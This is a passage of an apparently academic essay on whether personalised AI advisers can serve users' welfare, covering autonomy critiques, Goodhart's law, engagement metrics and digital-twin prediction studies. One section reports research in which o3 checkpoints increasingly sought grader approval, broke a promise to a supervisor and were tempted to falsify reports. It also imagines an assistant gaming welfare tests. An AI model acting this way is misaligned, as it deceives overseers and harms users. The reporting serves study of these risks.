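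This is a good reply to anyone who would forbid delegation, but McCord doesn't propose that, and it does less to remove his worry. A mechanic handles one small part of a customer's life and doesn't tell her where to drive. McCord has in mind an adviser on cars, investments, medical treatment and careers at once, which could also influence what she decides to delegate. He also expects the damage to be unequal. People who already deliberate well would use the engine for information, while people without that habit would let it decide. If he is right, the average effect on users' judgment could be small even if the people with the least practice lost a great deal.

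### Knowledge that comes from choosing

McCord argues that, for Hayek, much useful knowledge comes into existence only as people face uncertainty, bear the consequences of their choices and adjust. An AI with enough data might collect scattered knowledge that already exists, but not knowledge that people have yet to form in this way. Koralus applies a similar idea to individuals, arguing that people partly discover their values and reasons by making decisions.

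A law graduate who has never taught doesn't know whether she would prefer teaching to legal work, so her data can't contain the answer. If she takes a teaching job, she might dislike the marking but love explaining things to teenagers, and that preference would exist partly because she took the job. An AI might predict it from the experience of similar graduates, so Hayek's point doesn't make personal advice useless. But it limits how high *r* can go, probably most for decisions that change the person who makes them.

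Welfarists can also value learning by trying things. An AI that aimed at the graduate's lifetime welfare would sometimes tell her to try a term of teaching because neither of them could predict how it would go. That would answer McCord's objection fairly well in her case, unless the AI relied on its best guess and she never tried anything else.

The harm is harder to estimate when it is to people's ability to cope with change. Koralus gives the example of pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a final-salary pension, and it was sensible to accept it without much thought. Later schemes required more planning from people who had probably had little practice at it. Automatic enrolment solves that problem, but it again teaches people to accept what they are given, which would serve them badly if the economy changed and the default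 stopped suiting them. Koralus isn't predicting this, but he wants anyone who designs a default to ask how it affects people's ability to adapt, as well as whether it is right for them now. Welfarism is compatible with that request, but the answer depends on changes nobody has foreseen, so nobody can estimate the harm and it is easy to leave out.

### Advice that changes its own standard

An adviser can also change the preferences by which people later judge it. Sunstein gives the example of Mary, whose default health plan is cheap but limited. She likes it and keeps it. If her default were instead a more expensive plan with fuller cover, she would like and keep that one. Either way, Mary would agree that she is better off. Sunstein concludes that there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis" in choosing her default.

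Sugden (2017) stood by his criticism in a reply. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), he argued that preferences that depend on context can't be used to judge which context to adopt. He and Sunstein disagree less about Mary's case than they seem to, since both accept that her approval can't settle which plan she should have, though Sunstein thinks facts about her welfare might settle it.

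An AI that gave advice every day could have a much larger effect than one default. McCord describes a user whose preferences are her own at first, but who eventually wants whatever the engine recommends. Suppose the AI's advice is initially 10 points from what suits her, and her tastes then move 8 points towards it. Her loss, measured as the squared distance between the advice and her current tastes, falls from 100 to 4 even though the advice has not changed. Her satisfaction and the AI's accuracy in predicting her choices would both rise, so neither would show that the advice had been good for her.

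A welfarist might reply that a woman who has come to like her life is better off, whatever made her like it. Parents and teachers shape tastes all the time, and someone who learns to enjoy exercise has gained something. But an AI could also satisfy its users by teaching them to expect less. To call that a loss, a welfarist needs an account of welfare that requires more than satisfying whatever preferences a person ends up with. The account might include health, friendship or enjoyment over a lifetime, and each would need its own measure.

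Asking people for their approval beforehand as well as afterwards would be a partial safeguard. Luke, another of Sunstein's characters, wants to take his heart medicine but sometimes forgets, and he is very glad of his doctor's text reminders. His approval is good evidence because he already had the goal before the reminders began. Mary's approval is not good evidence, because she had no settled preference beforehand.

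### An AI that asks questions

Koralus proposes that AI systems should help people judge for themselves, much as a good philosophy tutor does. Such a tutor makes sure that students have considered the main questions about a subject, but doesn't try to convert them to the tutor's own view. Koralus calls the goal erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. A person's judgment is in equilibrium when considering any of an appropriate range of further questions wouldn't change it. If a question does change the person's mind, Koralus argues, the new judgment is still their own, because they changed it by their own standards.

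He illustrates this with a food delivery app. In a hurry, he might order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and he would probably make the same choice after long reflection. Then the app shows him a large sign showing what is most popular today. He worries that he is missing out and orders that instead. The sign removed no options and may be accurate, but it led him to a choice that he wouldn't stand by if he thought about it.

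An assistant of this kind might ask Nora whether she is hungry or bored, and whether she still agrees with what she said on Sunday, but it wouldn't move the ice cream to the bottom of her shopping list. If she had considered those questions and wanted the ice cream anyway, it would let the matter drop.

Koralus wants such systems to be highly personalized, private enough to protect freedom of thought, and under the user's control, with competing agents to choose from. They would draw on sets of questions that communities of truth-seekers develop and keep revising. His proposal is an outline, and he acknowledges that building such systems would pose significant conceptual and technical problems. The Cosmos Institute supported his work with grants and published McCord's essay, so the two men's criticisms of Sunstein are not entirely independent.

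Welfarists could adopt the proposal if it left people better off. It would give users practice in judging and a chance to discover what they want. But it would lose some of the appeal of choice engines. Answering questions takes time, and people who would rather delegate might find it a nuisance. Forcing the questions on them would be what Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism. Questions would also do little for someone whose problem is self-control. Nora might answer each one sensibly and go on eating. Some users would think carefully and still choose badly, and a welfarist would have to count the harm even though Koralus would not consider it a failure.

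Asking questions would not remove the need for a standard either. Koralus says that a tutor's own view guides which questions the student explores, and that nobody can fully settle which range of questions is appropriate. An assistant that asked Nora about heart disease every night, and never about pleasure, would be steering her. But she could see what it was asking and tell it to stop, which is harder when the assistant has reordered a list without telling her.

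### Where welfarists have to disagree

Much of this criticism gives welfarists reason to be more cautious but does not refute welfarism. They can count weakened judgment, missed discoveries and lowered expectations against an AI if these make people's lives worse. A welfarist who agrees with Mill that deciding for oneself is part of living well can treat it as one component of welfare and weigh it against the others.

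McCord sometimes goes further. He compares a person whose welfare is high because of her own excellent judgment with one whose welfare is high because of an engine's, and says they are in opposite positions with respect to their freedom. If their welfare is equal, including whatever deciding for oneself adds to it, a welfarist has no reason to prefer either life. To prefer the self-governing one, McCord has to hold that self-rule matters in addition to how well a person's life goes. He would then be rejecting the welfarist's premise that what counts is whether the person ends up better off, and no improvement in AI could answer that objection.

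Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, rejects the welfarist premise, holding that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy. He imagines an AI far more intelligent than people that acts in humanity's best interests, and compares life under it to a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for an adult who can't. His main argument is a reply to defenders of American slavery, who used to describe a "happy slave". Krook answers that people deprived of freedom cannot be truly happy. A welfarist can accept that answer, because it supports the view that losing autonomy makes a life much worse, but not the view that nothing could make up for the loss. To support the stronger view, Krook would have to grant that the people under the AI's care were flourishing and still object.

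Many people would still object, but most of them would also grab the arm of Conly's man with the anti-freeze, even if he told them to let go. They therefore accept that a small loss of autonomy can be worth a large gain in welfare, and have to explain why larger losses are different.

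## Measures that stand in for welfare

A company that accepted the welfarist's premise and wanted its AI assistant to leave people better off would still have to choose what to train it to do. Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. A person or a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody can observe welfare directly, so the score has to come from a proxy such as clicks, ratings or savings. Detailed knowledge of a user helps the system find whatever raises that user's score, but it doesn't remove the need for a proxy. If the score differs systematically from the user's welfare, the difference adds to *b* in the savings model.

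### What each measure misses

The best proxy for welfare depends on what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) sorts theories of welfare into four families. Hedonic theories hold that welfare is pleasure and freedom from suffering. Conative theories hold that it is getting what you want, or what you would want if you were informed. Objective list theories hold that things such as friendship and understanding are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Perfectionist theories hold that welfare is exercising human capacities well, as a brave or wise person does.

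| Measure | Theory it fits best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, such as clicks and time spent | Satisfied desires, if people do what they want | Choices that people regret |
| Ratings straight after a conversation | Pleasure, at that moment | Later consequences, including those of unwelcome advice that was right |
| Stated goals | Satisfied desires, if people have thought about them | Goals that people never mention or have outgrown |
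| Self-reported well-being weeks later | Pleasure over a longer period | Whether the advice caused the change, and whether people now expect less |
| Health or financial outcomes | Objective goods | Whatever people gave up to get them |

Advice that scores well on one of these measures can score badly on another. If the nephew who dreads office work takes the secure job, his savings will rise, but his reports of well-being will probably fall. A cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy to stay fertile achieves her stated goal but does badly on a health measure. Some measures are even further from welfare. A step count, for example, stands in for exercise, which in turn stands in for health.

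Laukkonen and colleagues would draw on all four families instead of choosing one. This is sensible, since few people think only pleasure or only achievement matters. But a grader that counts several goods has to weight them, and the theories don't specify the weights.

### When an impulsive self does the clicking

Engagement is the easiest measure to collect, and it seems to respect people's choices. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how it can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

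In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Suppose Nora opens a video app. After each video there is a probability *q* that her reflective self still wants more. While she does, a video is worth *v* to her on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Each video also takes time that would be worth *W* to her elsewhere, say in bed. Finally, there is a probability *p* that a video catches her impulsive self, in which case she watches the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. On average, then,

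videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. If her welfare from a visit would be negative, her reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With *v* at 1.5, *W* at 1 and *q* at 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness *p* | Videos watched | Nora's welfare |
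|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that kept whichever version got the most viewing would move down this table, and its viewing figures would rise each time until Nora abruptly quit. It could also have reached 13 videos by making them better. If *p* were 0 and *q* rose to about 0.923, she would want and watch 13 videos, and her welfare would be 6.5 instead of 2. The company couldn't tell the two cases apart from the length of her visits.

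Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is close to optimal for the user when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Maximizing engagement can fail even users who don't act on impulse, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. An AI assistant that spread an answer over ten messages would likewise increase engagement without helping the user more.

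The model stipulates that the reflective self is right, so it assumes an answer to who decides what counts as a bias. Given that assumption, a little survey data is enough to estimate *p*. If Nora meant to watch 10 videos and watched 13, the excess of 3 equals *p*/(1 − *p*), so *p* is 0.75. But the company shouldn't then make regret its new target, because regret is also zero for people who never open the app.

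### What Twitter users wanted to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated each tweet, in random order and without knowing which list it came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

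Overall, users liked the tweets from the engagement ranking slightly more than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological list's, by 0.18. The engagement ranking also selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking increased the time people spent on the site.

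So engagement was a weak proxy for what users said they wanted, and among political tweets it favored the ones they wanted less. This doesn't show that the ranking harmed them. The study covers a single point in time, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and wanting to see a tweet is only a proxy for being better off.

Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, choosing the ten that the person most wanted to see. This list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. Ranking by stated preference therefore reduced anger and partisanship but may have created a new problem by leaving out the other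 side's tweets, though a larger pool might have contained more civil ones. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, most of the problem went away.

### Goodhart's law

A reasonably accurate proxy can fail once people act on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

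*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, following Manheim and Garrabrant. Imagine a company that picks the version of its assistant whose users report the highest life satisfaction:

- **Regressional:** The reports are partly luck, so the winning version is probably not as good as its score.
- **Extremal:** Reports may track welfare well for ordinary assistants and badly for one so heavily optimized that it behaves unlike any of them.
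- **Causal:** Contented users may ask about gardening more often, but steering everybody towards gardening won't make them content.
- **Adversarial:** A team whose pay depends on the score may learn to send the survey on sunny weekends.

The damage from optimizing a stand-in measure depends heavily on rare, large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur.

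Suppose a company can generate many versions of an assistant, whose true benefits follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The company's measure of benefit is exactly right for 999 versions in every 1,000. The remaining one has no benefit but scores 10, perhaps because it persuades users to report that they are happy. If the company tests 10 versions and keeps the top scorer, the average true benefit is about 1.5. With 100 versions it rises to about 2.3. With 1,000 it falls to about 1.2, and with 10,000 it is practically zero, because the top scorer is almost always a version with no benefit.

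Making the measure more accurate for typical candidates would not help here, since it is already perfect for them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that the measure's errors are independent of the goal, and still find a case in which large, rare errors lead to over-optimization. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats every training objective as at best a proxy for the true goal. If that is right, no developer can avoid the problem entirely.

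### When the model aims at the score

Training also risks teaching the model to pursue the grader's approval instead of what the grader was supposed to reward. As long as the grader rewards good behaviour, a model that aims at approval behaves just like one that aims to help. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in one training run that included no safety training.

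The researchers then trained copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. In a second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy writes in the style that its documents attribute to graders, the model is favoring the grader's preference. Averaged over 14 coding tests, this tendency grew from the earliest version to the latest, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. There was much less change when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

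In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. When the latest version had learned that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, it broke the promise 87 percent of the time. When it had learned that graders reward honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. The earliest version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. Results were similar in a test in which the model was tempted to falsify regulatory reports.

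This is strong evidence about these versions of o3, but it comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, some of which showed less clear growth. The study included no requests for life advice, but a developer who trained an assistant on users' later reports of well-being would need to rule out the same thing. An assistant that aimed at good reports might encourage users to expect less of their lives. It could also pass every test of concern for their welfare if it treated each test as another grader.

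### A proposal to train for long-run well-being

In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) nevertheless propose that each AI company offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. They imagine someone who keeps asking whether a love interest's ambiguous messages are a bad sign. "They're probably just busy" is comforting, and may be a fine answer on any given evening. Over several weeks it can keep the user from facing the truth, but a grader that scores one reply at a time will never penalize it.

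Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each taking more effort than the last. The first scores single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. The second comes from a separate model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by what happened later, for instance by how much users regretted their decisions. The first two signals stand in for later outcomes, which themselves stand in for welfare, so somebody has to check them against real outcomes. Anderson and colleagues would collect data on those outcomes through voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They would use the answers to evaluate models first, and to train them only where the measures had been validated.

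One objection to training on long-run outcomes is that they are too sparse and noisy. One reply is that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives, and nobody audits the results. This is a good argument for measuring long-run outcomes but a weaker one for training on them, because heavily optimizing a noisy measure of well-being could do more harm than lightly optimizing a crude one.

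To protect privacy, the proposed follow-ups would be voluntary and collect as little information as possible. This can make the results less accurate, because people who agree to follow-ups may differ from those who don't, and someone in crisis may stop answering.

Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by letting users choose the assistant's role. It could be a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch it off. Someone who knowingly asks for a coach has consented to being challenged, so this mostly isn't paternalism. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels could still steer people, and want audits of those too. Their answer succeeds, but the people who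 would gain most from a coach may prefer the concierge, which is a familiar difficulty for welfarists.

### Who may define flourishing

Any such mode needs a definition of well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, ask whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to supply it. They don't choose among these groups, but they reject a single central definition. They argue that the good life depends on local knowledge and personal tradeoffs, so any central attempt to define it "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". This applies Hayek's argument to the system's target as well as its advice.

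One proposal is to separate a model's abilities from its values and let many providers compete to supply the values. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online community might set its own norms through a council. Its proponents also favour public deliberation, and cite a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative group of about a thousand people to draft principles for a model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and did as well as before on standard tests.

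The word "inevitably" is too strong. Welfarists already accept some paternalism, so to persuade them, an objection must show that a central definition of welfare would be wrong for many people. It would be wrong for many people on careers or religion, but hardly on avoidable hospital visits. In a market in values, people would also choose packages partly by how pleasant they are to use, which could make short-term approval the real target again. Laukkonen and colleagues don't resolve this problem.

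### How far better measurement could help

Better measurement could help companies most when they compare versions of an assistant. Suppose life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 2, and a new version raises the average by 0.1. By the usual rule of thumb, a randomized trial would need about 6,400 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users could easily run such a trial. It could also measure some of the losses that worry McCord. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can later do a task by themselves after an AI has helped them with it.

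But the case for personalized paternalism is about individuals, and an average gain of 0.1 could mean that half the users gained 0.3 and the rest lost 0.1. Analysing smaller groups would give a closer estimate, but still only an average for similar people. For small, repeated choices such as when to go to bed, a system could compare one person's outcomes under different advice. People don't choose careers often enough for that comparison, and we can't measure how the law graduate would have fared if she had never tried teaching.

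Developers could at least train on some measures and keep others back as checks. If an update raised users' reported well-being while their sleep and savings got worse, either the assistant would have learned to elicit better reports or the users would have found something they valued more than either. The developers would have to ask users which had happened, preferably through someone other than the assistant.

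## Prediction tests of how well AI knows individual people

Sunstein's argument assumes that an AI system with enough data about someone can work out what suits that particular person. Researchers have tested part of this assumption by measuring how well language models predict individuals' answers. They collect a person's answers to many questions, give a model some of them, and ask it to answer the remaining questions as that person would. A model set up this way is called a digital twin.

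People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so researchers often ask them again about two weeks later. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers and a digital twin matches 72 percent, the twin's retest-normalized accuracy is 72/80, or 90 percent. This ratio allows for noise in people's answers, but it can exceed 100 percent. If a woman would say yes to a question nine times in ten, her answers on two occasions will match 82 percent of the time, but a twin that always predicts yes will be right 90 percent of the time, which gives it a normalized accuracy of about 110 percent.

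A bigger problem is that a model can score well on accuracy by guessing what most people say. Suppose 80 of 100 workers prefer a secure job to an exciting one. A model that predicts "secure" for everybody is right about 80 of them without knowing anything about any individual, but it is wrong about all 20 exceptions, such as the nephew who dreads office work. If it instead predicted "exciting" for 20 workers chosen at random, it would still be right about 68 workers on average, and the correlation between its predictions and their answers would be about zero. Correlation across people is therefore a better measure for personalized advice, because it depends on whether the model can tell people apart.

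The same thing happens when people predict each other's choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said what treatment they would want after a stroke, and their surrogates, the people who might have to decide for them, tried to predict their answers. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 96 percent of the predictions were right. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, and the surrogates correctly identified only one of the five who didn't.

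### Two-hour interviews

The most encouraging results come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Their AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers have since rerun the predictions with a recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 survey questions, the results were:

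| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Guessing the most common answer already achieves a retest-normalized accuracy of 75 percent, so the best simulation's 92 percent closed about two thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency. The simulation had captured something about individuals, because its answers matched the person's more often (73 percent) than they matched those of a simulation with no personal information (64 percent). A simulation given only demographic facts matched the no-information simulation more often than it matched the person.

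Part of its success came from looking up answers in the interviews, which stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. For instance, a participant who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. An AI assistant with months of conversation could often find or infer answers in the same way.

In the economic games, where people made choices like how much money to share with a stranger, the interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Always guessing the sample average gave 0.28, and using people's own choices from a retest gave 0.21. The games are only a small sample of behaviour, but people had money at stake, so they are closer than attitude questions to the decisions paternalists care about. The simulations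 leaned too far towards the choices that earned the most money. Sharing money with a stranger isn't necessarily a mistake, but an adviser with this tendency could easily misread it as one.

Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed.

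### Digital twins in new situations

Olivier Toubia and colleagues built the public data set Twin-2K-500 from 2,058 Americans' answers to over 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a model uses a person's answers to 500 questions to predict their answers to another 88, spread over 17 tasks. Toubia's team reported an accuracy of about 72 percent, which is 88 percent of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions again. The team did not compare this with a model's accuracy when given only demographic facts.

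Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made that comparison. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The accuracy score measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that is one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.833.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
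|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Asking each person nearly two and a half hours of questions therefore made predictions almost no more accurate than using demographic facts alone. It improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, far below the roughly 0.63 that AI needed in the savings model just to match people's own choices. The 0.63 was also a correlation with what is best for people.

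Peng and colleagues identify five distortions in the twins' answers. The answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes because they stayed too close to the model's generic answers (insufficient individuation). They were closer to the answers of twins built from demographic facts than to those of the people themselves (stereotyping). They were more accurate for people who had more education, higher incomes or moderate politics (representation bias). They showed ideological biases, including more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. They also showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people's own answers (hyper-rationality).

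Hyper-rationality in digital twins is a problem for the welfarist, because a choice engine has to recognise who is about to make a mistake. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several newer models for it on the Twin-2K-500 data. Average accuracy was 67.8 to 72.0 percent, but correlations on individual questions were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. The human participants had shown 16 classic effects from research on biased judgment, and the models reproduced 5 to 11 of them. In one scenario, about 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting, but at most 9.4 percent of twins refused in the five models with reported figures.

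Sunstein wants choice engines to steer people towards what they would choose without biases. A hyper-rational twin would help with this if it removed only the person's errors and kept their tastes, but the low correlations suggest that it loses many of the tastes as well.

### Richer data and newer models

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models predict people better with personal data than without it. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them. Scores drawn at random from a large population, an easy benchmark to beat, had an average error of 0.68. Gemma, a small Google model, had an error of 0.47 without any posts, lower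 than GPT-4's with them.

Accuracy also varied widely between people. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Across the study, predictions tended to be worst for people with unusual traits, who have the most to gain from personal advice. But the models were old or small, and users had typically written fewer than 900 words, so the result is weak evidence about a current assistant with a long conversation history.

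More detailed data can help a good deal. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, which had over 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. They tested 60 combinations of model and method on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent and the best correlation was 0.59, three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found. Picking the best of 60 combinations inflates the result somewhat, but the difference is probably due more to the choice of questions. The held-back questions came from the same survey as the model's data, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies.

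The relevance of the data seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma predicted personality nearly as well from a person's most relevant answers as from all of them. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. So an assistant is more likely to be right that a man will reorder his usual ramen than that he would enjoy living abroad. Interviews don't solve this problem either. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about their work and had AI agents predict what each would think of new AI product ideas. The agents matched the overall spread of opinion but not the opinions of particular people, so Wang and Siu call them "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise".

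Newer models have so far improved these predictions less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none of their alternatives beat the correlation of 0.232 from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models and richer data improve some measures but don't reliably make the twins a substitute for human answers. It also shows that twins can predict an average effect well while predicting individual answers poorly. People often choose differently when the same options are described as losses instead of gains, and twins in the Twin-2K-500 data reproduced this effect at roughly the right size. Yet among people who saw the same description, the correlation between their answers and their twins' answers was 0.003. The median across 12 such experiments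 was 0.028. These twins might help an official predict how a population will respond to a new form, but they would be little use for deciding which individuals need help with it.

### Motives inferred from a computer screen

Questionnaires record what people can say about themselves. A system that recorded what they did might detect something they had missed, which would be a stronger answer to Mill. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built such a system, which takes screenshots of a person's computer use over several days and describes what the person was doing. A language model then groups observations that recur or conflict, suggests a motive behind each group, and repeats the process across days. For example, one man often checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in coding competitions and his peers' salaries, and the system inferred that he judged himself by comparison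 with others.

Nine people rated the system's inferences alongside plainer factual statements from an earlier method, giving 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. They found the inferences much more revealing (1.17 against −0.37) and slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Another 12 people rated actions that an AI agent proposed for their own tasks. Actions based on the inferred motives scored higher for meeting underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7) and the same for immediate usefulness.

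One participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the conclusion the system drew about her. That is better evidence of new personal knowledge than the list of dog breeds ChatGPT gave Sunstein. But people readily accept general descriptions of personality as true of themselves. In a stronger test, participants would try to pick out the inferences about themselves from a set that included inferences about other participants.

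The system observed one student only during her spring break and drew conclusions that didn't fit the rest of her year. It told another participant, a researcher, that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and treated this as a problem. He agreed about the tension but not that it was bad for him. More screenshots might have corrected the system's conclusions about the student, but they wouldn't have settled how much cooking with friends is worth to the researcher.

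### Patients who cannot choose

Doctors sometimes have to treat patients who can't make decisions and have left no instructions. In many countries a relative or other surrogate must then try to choose as the patient would have. The surrogate's prediction replaces the patient's choice, as an AI assistant's prediction would replace a user's choice if the assistant acted without asking.

Even close relatives find it hard to predict a person's choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates considered hypothetical scenarios, nearly all about life-saving treatment. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 percent of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, and discussing the patient's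 wishes beforehand made no significant difference.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar traits, such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that a decision about someone's life should reflect that person's own values, not those of a demographic group. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing a language model trained on the individual's own writings and records. As *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out, it could be most useful when no treatment is medically best and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. But guessing the most common answer helps least in those cases, so the predictor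 would need information specific to the patient. The Facebook results give some reason to doubt that social media posts can supply it.

Even a correct prediction is not consent. A surgeon who is certain that a conscious patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty (making the decision yourself) from autonomy as authenticity (the decision fitting your preferences). Predictions and surrogates can both serve only authenticity, so the objection that prediction is not consent has little force when the patient is in a coma. It has much more force against an AI that relies on a prediction when it could ask the user.

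Doctors who trust an algorithm over relatives because relatives are biased might be tempted to trust it over patients too, since patients are also biased. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) raises the possibility of overruling the considered preferences of competent patients for this reason, but does not recommend it.

### Predicted choices and what is good for people

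In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. A predictor trained on choices couldn't have shown them what was best. Even perfect prediction would establish only what a patient would have decided, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes from the moral claim that others should act on it.

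The same is true of the digital twin studies. A twin that correctly predicted that Nora would choose ice cream would get a perfect score, but that score wouldn't show whether she should eat it.

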